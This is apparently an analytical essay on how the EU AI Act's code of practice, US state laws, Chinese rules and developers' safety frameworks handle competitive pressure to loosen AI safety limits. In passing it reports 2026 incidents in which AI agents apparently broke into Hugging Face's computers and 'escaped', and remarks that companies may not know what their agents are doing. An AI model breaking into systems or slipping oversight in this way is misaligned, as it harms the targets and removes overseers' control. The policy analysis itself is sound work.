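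A developer can also change its tiers. If Alder turned out to be more capable than expected, its developer could revise the Framework shortly before release to raise the top tier. Competition makes this tempting, because keeping the old limit would put the developer at an immediate disadvantage, while the harm may never occur.

The code constrains a company's choice of risk tiers. The company must justify them, include a safety margin, and record every change to its Framework with the reasons. The AI Office sees the unredacted Framework and can question it. These requirements make it harder for a company to adopt a limit it can't defend, but they do less to prevent a defensible limit that is looser than a rival's, because the code contains no common standard to measure it against.

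The second draft of the code asked companies to define risk tiers, where possible, on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The drafters removed this from the third draft because it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. That freedom has some justification, because methods for measuring dangerous capabilities are still developing, and a premature common threshold might be too strict for one kind of model and too loose for another. Companies might also train models to score just below it. But without a comparable scale, it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether companies are competing by loosening their limits.

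### Critics of the code and the drafters' replies

Some critics thought the code focused on the wrong dangers. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models, complained that the third draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while reducing transparency requirements overall. It was particularly concerned about the effect on smaller organisations. A wider objection is that the code's list of systemic risks is speculative and makes companies study disasters that may never happen, at the expense of harms that people already experience.

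The code's preamble includes the precautionary principle as an answer to this objection. Signatories recognise the principle's importance for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and agree to take current trends into account. The objection is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own computers, so the concerns about cyber offence and loss of control are no longer purely theoretical. Evidence about weapons is harder to obtain because the harm will hopefully never occur, so companies have to rely largely on tests.

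*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), criticized the list of selected risks for omitting discrimination and invasion of privacy, although the AI Act gives both as examples. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil-society groups added that the draft included fundamental rights only for information, which they argued made it unfit as a model for future standards.

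The final code partly addresses this criticism. Risks to fundamental rights are one of the five types that companies must consider, and discrimination and privacy are among the examples they must draw on. But each company still decides whether its model poses such a risk. It could conclude that discrimination is not "specific" to the most capable models, since older and weaker ones discriminate too, although it cannot use that argument to avoid assessing the four specified risks.

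One commitment in the second draft required companies to assess regularly whether their Frameworks were adequate and whether they were following them. According to the third draft, many of those consulted, especially providers, thought this would create too much paperwork for too little benefit. The drafters removed the assessment of whether companies were following their Frameworks, along with the fixed six-monthly cycle for repeating evaluations. They also dropped the numerical performance targets, partly because companies could meet them without improving safety. The number of commitments specific to systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and ten in the final code.

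The number of commitments is a poor measure of the burden, because the drafters merged many of them. The final code also restored some earlier requirements. Companies must review at least once a year whether they have followed their Frameworks, and must usually update the Model Reports for their most capable models every six months. Small and medium-sized companies can provide less detail. The remaining burden is easier to justify if all competitors bear it.

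Other changes support the opposite criticism, that the code is too weak. The third draft required companies to meet at least the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. In the final code, each company sets its own security goal but must plan for a minimum set of threats. The second draft required companies to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions. Since the third draft, they have had to publish only what is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The drafters explained that this was closer to the AI Act, and the code cannot impose duties that go beyond the Act.

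Even if that explanation is right, they could still add competition to the list of sources, because the Act already requires providers to assess the sources of systemic risk. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027.

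## Which laws and standards bind all competitors?

In the two-developer game, a rule that made both developers careful would raise each one's expected winnings from 40 to 50 without either having to trust the other. A company can sincerely ask for such a rule while still cutting corners.

The argument is much weaker if the rule covers only one developer. Suppose A must be careful but B may cut safety. B does so and wins 80% of the time, and a fifth of those wins end in disaster, so the chance of disaster is 16%, compared with 20% under no rule. Regulating half the competitors removes only a fifth of the danger because the careful developer usually loses to the careless one. It also cuts A's expected winnings from 40 to 20, which gives A a strong reason to lobby against the rule. The reach of a real rule therefore matters as much as its content. Enforcement matters as much too, since an unenforced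 rule binds only the developers that choose to obey it.

### One law, several ways to comply

The AI Act binds every provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, but each can choose whether to sign the code of practice. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed. No large Chinese developer is on the Commission's list either.

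Meta's absence from the code matters more for a race over safety than xAI's partial signature. If Meta has a model with systemic risk, it must still assess and reduce that risk, but it can propose its own methods, which the AI Office has to judge case by case. Those methods might be stricter or looser than the code's, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. By staying out, Meta forgoes the reduced paperwork and greater legal certainty that the Commission promises signatories. The Commission must also take signatories' commitments into account when it sets a fine, which presumably works in their favour.

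The Commission's enforcement powers start only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This gives established developers a small advantage, which shrinks as they replace those models.

### The first requests for information

Sources disagree about when the Commission first used the powers it gained on 2 August 2026. Mondaq dates the first requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August. The 29 August date cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that requests had already gone to more than 30 companies. The confusion probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible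 for technology, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq counts more than 30 in the copyright group alone, but Virkkunen's figures fit the Commission's overall total better.

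The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or other AI systems, and how they monitor use after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission asked what access companies give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations.

The AI Office also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluation should work. Anews' *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI* (2026) reports that regulators are also advising on how much time to allow for it. The advice on timing could affect competition more than any of the questions, because it could turn the code's example of 20 business days into a minimum for all the leading companies.

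The code's list of risk sources omits competition, but Virkkunen gave it as a reason for the rules. She told TVN24 that competition is now so tough worldwide that companies may release products without enough testing.

On 11 September, after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, a spokesman for the European Commission said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5.

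On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the two companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, as the Portuguese news site ECO reports in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wants to know how the two companies have changed their safety practices and whether newer models are harder to monitor.

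By early December the Commission had announced no fines or formal proceedings under these rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

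### How quickly and how hard can the Commission act?

The Commission prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with providers before resorting to its formal powers, according to its help page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the company's answers are inadequate or if the EU's scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk.

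*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including the model's source code and parameters. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do. Without that power, a company could learn which tests the inspectors run and train its next model to pass them.

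Fines take longer. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, and each new step in the investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. The provider can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Leading developers release new models every few months, so a fine may come long after the model has been replaced and no longer gives its provider an advantage.

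Interim measures are quicker than fines. If a case is urgent and a provider appears to have broken the rules, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. A company competing with other developers may fear losing a few months of European sales more than a fine several years later.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a provider with €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. For one with €20 million, the maximum is €15 million, or three-quarters of a year's sales, although any fine must be proportionate. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) states that the 7% maximum applies to practices the Act bans outright, although Anews gives it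 as the maximum here.

Because the ceiling is based on the previous year's turnover, it is lower relative to current sales for a fast-growing developer than for a competitor whose sales are flat. If a developer's turnover rose from €10 billion to €40 billion in a year, the ceiling would be €300 million, or 0.75% of current sales.

Inspections also require staff. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its compliance team, according to Soares. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If the current safety team divided its time equally among ten leading developers, fewer than four people would have to read each developer's reports, follow up its incidents and test its new models.

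Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the office should therefore focus on the few providers with the most capable models. This is sensible as long as the other providers are well behind, but a company close to the leader may have the most to gain by rushing. A related weakness, according to an open letter that Uuk describes, is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computation a company used and how its models performed in tests.

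Politics could also make enforcement uneven. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, he warned that it would pay "a very big price". If the Commission treated American developers more gently to avoid a dispute, their competitors would face stricter enforcement of the same rule.

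### What European standards cover so far

A harmonised standard could make the duties more uniform than the code does, but publication alone does not give it legal effect. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. The European Commission says it then compares each standard with the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply only after it is listed, and a regulator who thinks one of them has broken the rules then has to show why.

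Work on the standards is well behind schedule. The Commission's first request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, and a second request moved it to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its AI systems meet the legal requirements. A standard on risk management was still a draft in May, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national bodies for comment. Lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were not ready.

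EN 18286 is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The Act also allows harmonised standards for the duties on general-purpose models, but JTC 21 does not appear to have published one. A developer could follow EN 18286 fully and still not know how long to test a model for hacking ability or what result should stop a release. For now, the code comes closest to a common text on those questions, but it leaves each company to decide what result should stop a release.

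### What the international standards add

Four documents from outside the EU's system are widely used or cited. All of them are voluntary.

| Document | What it adds | How it treats competition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements for a company's AI policies, responsibilities, impact assessments and internal audits; auditors can certify compliance | Mentions the competitive landscape as part of a company's surroundings |
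| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on applying the general risk-management cycle to AI; no certificate | No measure against pressure to rush |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | A US government framework with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage | No measure against pressure to rush |
| Berkeley profile for general-purpose AI (2023, since updated) | Detailed steps for developers of general-purpose models, based on the NIST and ISO documents | Hopes that shared norms will let developers compete without compromising safety |

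The two ISO standards and the NIST framework are meant for almost any organisation that develops or uses AI. Anthony Barrett and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote their profile because developers of general-purpose models face problems that these documents cover only briefly. A bank can assess a model for one purpose, but the model's developer has to consider uses it never intended. The profile recommends that developers of the most advanced models set limits on unacceptable risk, have experts attack the model before release, and use the results to decide whether to release it.

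Of the four, the Berkeley profile comes closest to fitting the common-rule argument, but that argument depends on developers having to comply, and the profile is voluntary. A developer can ignore it without penalty and may reach the market first. ISO/IEC 42001 has a little more force, because a large customer can refuse to buy from a company without a certificate. But the certificate shows that a company has a system for managing risk and gives little indication of how much risk it accepts, so two rivals with very different limits could both have one.

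### Two meanings of "state of the art"

European rules often require companies to meet the "state of the art", but the term's meaning varies between documents. In the Commission's 2023 request to the standards bodies, it has its traditional engineering sense of a developed stage of technical capability, based on consolidated findings, that practitioners accept as good practice. It need not include research that is still experimental. The code of practice sets a higher bar than accepted practice, at the forefront of research, governance and technology.

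Suppose five developers test their models for hacking ability for 30, 20, 20, 10 and 10 days, and the longest test finds dangers the others miss. A regulator would probably accept 20 days under the first meaning, but could ask all five to test for 30 under the second.

Competition then intensifies, and the five companies cut their testing to 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5 days. Accepted practice falls to about ten days, and each company that meets it can truthfully say it follows industry practice. The forefront is harder to lower, because the evidence for 30 days remains even when companies test for less time. But someone outside the first company has to know about that evidence. If the company kept its results confidential, 20 days would now look like the forefront.

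Under the code's definition, rivals may have to match a better test, which gives a developer a reason to publish one. But publishing also commits the developer to a procedure it may later want to drop, so it might prefer to keep a costly test private. No good evidence yet shows which effect is stronger.

A bar based on what most leading firms do will therefore probably fall as they compete. Even if it stayed the same, it would protect less as models became more capable, because more capable models need harder tests. The code's bar is more likely to rise, especially if researchers outside the competing firms help to set it. The EU's scientific panel of 60 experts could do some of this work. But the code's bar is also less certain. A company can look up accepted practice in a published standard, whereas experts may disagree about where the forefront is, and a company facing a fine would exploit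 their disagreement.

### California, New York and China

Developers that sell worldwide also face rules elsewhere. California has passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York has passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, both for the largest developers. China regulates generative AI mainly through interim measures from 2023.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | China, interim measures |
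|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | More than 10^26 operations in training; most duties apply only above $500 million of annual revenue | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million of annual revenue | Services open to the public in mainland China; no computation threshold |
| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Control content; for services that could influence public opinion, pass a security assessment and register |
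| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by other laws; authorities can also suspend the service |
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | In force since August 2023 |

SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Each large developer decides what its framework contains, so the law, like the EU code, sets no common limit on risk. But the state can penalise a developer for violating the framework it has published. A developer can still lower its standards to keep up with a rival, though if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

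The New York legislature first passed a bill somewhat different from California's, but later amendments made the two similar. The amendments also provided for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The similarity is useful when developers are competing, because a company gains little by choosing one state over the other. Both states set their computation threshold ten times higher than the EU's, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has special duties in the EU but none under either state law.

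Chinese regulators are mainly concerned with what a service tells the public, including political content. In practice, a company has to register a chatbot before opening it to the public, so no competitor can gain time by skipping that step. The EU has no equivalent step. But a Chinese registration is much stronger evidence that a service controls its content than that the model won't help someone attack a hospital's computers. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities published in September 2025, discusses loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it.

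### Where the common rules stop

The AI Act regulates models on the market, but a developer may never sell its most capable one. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. According to Recital 97, the Act's duties also don't apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that plans to release a model has duties during training, but it is less clear whether those duties apply to a model it plans to keep for itself.

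This gap matters in a race because a developer could use such a model to write code and design its successor without meeting the full set of European duties. The developer would gain speed, and the pressure to cut corners would shift from release to internal development. The summer's break-ins began during testing, so they may show how far the exemption reaches. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat them as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. SB 53 partly covers the gap by requiring large developers to send California regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

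Developers can also avoid the EU's rules by staying out of its market. The AI Office has sent requests to Chinese companies, but the Commission has no power over a Chinese or American model whose developer does not offer it in Europe. A company could launch at home first, gain users and revenue there, and finish its European paperwork later. The size of the EU market discourages this, because many companies would rather test every model once, to the strictest standard they face, than run two procedures. That incentive is weakest when a lead of a few weeks is very valuable, which is also when a common rule would be most useful.

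Where the rules apply, the maximum penalties differ greatly. For a developer with annual sales of $40 billion, California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about 13 minutes of sales, and New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation equals about 40 minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual sales equals 11 days.

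## What do developers' own safety policies say about rivals?

The EU code and California's SB 53 both let each developer decide how much risk its safety framework allows. The leading developers began publishing these frameworks before either text existed, and several described in them what they might do if a rival took less care.

### The original promise

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic made "if-then" promises to stop if a model reached a certain capability before the required safeguards were in place. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed protection against persistent misuse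 and theft by criminals and other non-state attackers.

If Anthropic couldn't provide that protection immediately, it could use an equally safe stopgap, such as blocking the model's answers. If no stopgap was good enough, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the model's parameters if the problem was theft. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was ready.

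A promise like this is most useful if a company makes it early, before anyone knows who will be ahead or how much the company would lose by delaying. Anthropic also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's precautions. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

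With encouragement from governments, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. These Frontier AI Safety Commitments don't make an exception if a rival is careless, but they are voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds.

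Anthropic's own promise had an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the second version broadened it. Under a footnote in Version 2.2, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that its own addition to the risk would be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

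### What changed on 24 February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise to stop, citing a collective action problem like the one in the two-developer game. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

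Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post the same day. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. American politics had also moved towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since RAND had described its own highest level of security as "currently not possible".

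Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because passing one could force an expensive pause.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry:

| If a model can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
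| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security, or improve them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help experts develop new kinds of such weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses; advise governments on the threat | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security against attackers backed by states |
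| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue security projects, monitor its own development work and publish its findings | Show that no user, thief or insider, including the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the policy change weakened only its promises about future ones. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic would adopt strong safeguards by default but could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Now it will adopt weaker safeguards by default and strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The choice of default matters a lot when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the default then applies.

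### Public goals, risk reports and outside review

To compensate, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it doesn't treat as firm commitments. One goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Such a goal is easier to check than a promise to be careful, but Anthropic both chose it and judged whether it had been met.

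The other addition is a Risk Report every three to six months, covering released models and some that Anthropic uses only internally. Each report must explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misaligned models into eight claims, so critics can dispute each one separately. The reports can also contain embarrassing facts. According to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August report disclosed an 11-month gap in the bioweapon filters and downgraded one of Anthropic's verdicts from February.

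Anthropic must have an outsider review a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their comments. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has also been able to request a review.

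In October Anthropic went further than the policy requires by agreeing to give six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own risk team's. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic can't block METR's findings but can require METR to remove certain confidential information. The arrangement makes it harder for Anthropic to understate a risk, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop if METR finds one.

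### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", contains three promises:

| Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It is in the lead.** It has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
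| **Its competitors are careful.** It has "strong evidence" that all competitors that have developed, or will soon develop, a highly capable frontier model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk for its own highly capable models, as far as it can tell, and to delay as needed until it does. |
| **A competitor has a better safeguard.** It has "strong evidence" that the safeguard reduces its priority risks significantly more than its own equivalent, and it could adopt it at comparable or lower effort or cost. | To make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard, but not necessarily to delay. |

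Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all close to developing a highly capable model, and only one rival can make a strong case that its model is safe. None of the three promises requires Anthropic to delay, because it isn't clearly ahead and not all its competitors are careful. One careless rival is enough to remove the duty, even though close races appear to be the most dangerous kind, based on Armstrong and colleagues' model.

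The burden of proof also favours continuing. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies and will have to use its judgement. If two developers adopted the second promise and each waited for strong evidence about the other, neither would have to act first. To address this, Anthropic says developers should make their precautions visible and that it intends to do so.

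The three promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, are the same as in February. But since version 3.1, in April, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it can also pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4 adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, though the decision is still Anthropic's.

The definition of "highly capable", which determines when the first two promises apply, has changed more. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, the term applied if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. AI tools that only kept progress from slowing down would not count. A developer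 could therefore hand over much of its research to AI before either promise took effect.

### What other developers allow themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for models that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced that version in April 2025, it said that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

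Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after the announcement. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may not last.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It reasoned that some safeguards do little for society unless all the relevant developers use them, so whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the least careful rival.

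Rivals have a less direct effect in Meta's framework of the same month. A model reached the most serious level, at which Meta would stop development, only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same, Meta's model might not meet that condition. xAI's August 2025 framework expressed some limits as test scores, such as a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK test. A fixed limit doesn't change when a rival weakens its safeguards, although xAI can still revise it.

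| Framework | Rival's conduct | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Passing a threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posing a serious risk to the world | Lowering safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing for regulation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Catching up, or failing to make a strong case for safety | Continuing without a duty to delay; existing safeguards against weapons stay |
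| OpenAI, April 2025 | Releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjusting safeguards, under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not adopting similar protections | Not adopting some protections |
| Meta, February 2025 | Making the same dangerous ability available | Possibly placing its own model in a lower risk category |

OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed. They require its safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's, which should slow a race to the bottom. But being only slightly more protective could satisfy this requirement. If several companies had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer.

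### How small additions become a large risk

These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what rival models already pose. Anthropic says this kind of analysis takes into account "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The comparison can be reasonable, because withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one.

However, the risk from many such releases can add up. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1%, and several developers release ten models between them, each raising that chance by 0.2 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully report that its model adds little to the existing risk, but after ten releases the chance has tripled to 3%. A fixed limit of 2% would have stopped the sixth release.

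A similar problem arises when developers remove safeguards. In this invented example, three developers have equally capable models with filters against cyberattacks:

| Developers without a filter | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| One | 3.0% |
| Two | 3.3% |
| Three | 3.5% |

Once the first developer removes its filter, attackers can use that model, so the other two add only 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points to the chance when they remove theirs. After all three have done so, any one developer that restored its own filter would reduce the chance by only 0.2 points. Those three separate reductions add up to 0.6 points, but restoring all the filters together would reduce the chance by 2.5, so most of the danger is missing from the companies' estimates of their own contributions.

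The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's description matters because marginal analysis treats rivals' risks as fixed, even though a rival may decide whether to keep its own filter based on what Anthropic does.

Anthropic has put some limits on this argument. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its own share of that risk is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These steps make it harder to use the argument casually, but they don't specify a level at which the industry-wide risk becomes too high.

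### Is it better for a careful developer to stay?

The main defence of the new policy is that a careful developer can do more good by staying at the frontier than by leaving it to careless ones. It can study the most capable models and show that precautions are practical. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way its practices spread to rivals. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually become much more interested in those practices.

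The defence is weaker if only one careless rival remains. In the earlier two-developer game, if one developer left, the race would end and the other would no longer gain by cutting safety, because it would expect 100 by being careful and 80 by being careless. The careful developer's absence could well make things worse if two or more rivals remained, or if a single remaining rival misjudged the danger. The real race has more than two competitors, so this part of Anthropic's argument is plausible.

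But a developer can pause without leaving the field. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Amodei called this substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company could lose its lead through a delay of that length and still continue its safety research.

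Safety research does not necessarily require being in first place. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". According to the post, Amodei himself accepts that a company can lead by example from second place. The post also objects that Anthropic's presence at the frontier, besides setting a good example, encourages others to race towards more powerful AI.

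Williams and Freund at first criticized the new policy but came to view it more positively. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, because a promise that a company won't keep can mislead people about how safe they are. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

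### Do the promises bind only when they cost nothing?

A common criticism is that companies keep safety promises only until they become burdensome. Appendix A gives this some support. Anthropic's first promise applies only while it has a lead, when waiting would hurt it least. The second applies when its competitors bear similar burdens. The third covers only safeguards that are no harder for Anthropic to adopt than for the competitor, and it doesn't require a delay.

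A leader that waits still loses sales and part of its lead, and Anthropic has to maintain its existing weapons safeguards even if every rival abandons theirs. thezvi also thinks several of Anthropic's past choices had significant downsides, including delaying Mythos and aggressively filtering biological questions.

Both leading developers also made sacrifices in 2026 that these promises don't seem to have required. Appendix A probably didn't require Anthropic to postpone its next model, since the company had no clear lead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes the company's training pause and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to its own safety standards. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs.

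But these decisions don't show that the promises are binding. A company that chooses to wait can choose differently next time, when a rival is closer or investors are less patient. Stronger evidence would be a company that wanted to release a model, had no safety exception to rely on, and held it back because of an earlier promise. Anthropic dropped the promise that would have provided the clearest test before that promise required it to pause.

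### Do competitor clauses fit the EU code?

Measure 4.2 of the EU code allows a signatory to proceed only if it judges its model's risks acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, but their competitor clauses are in voluntary policies, and each has a separate document for its legal duties. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the code's four specified risks. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it needs because version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't include cyberattacks or nuclear weapons among its main threats. According to thezvi, Calvin considers the compliance framework weaker than the scaling policy and complains that it has no binding rules on internal use.

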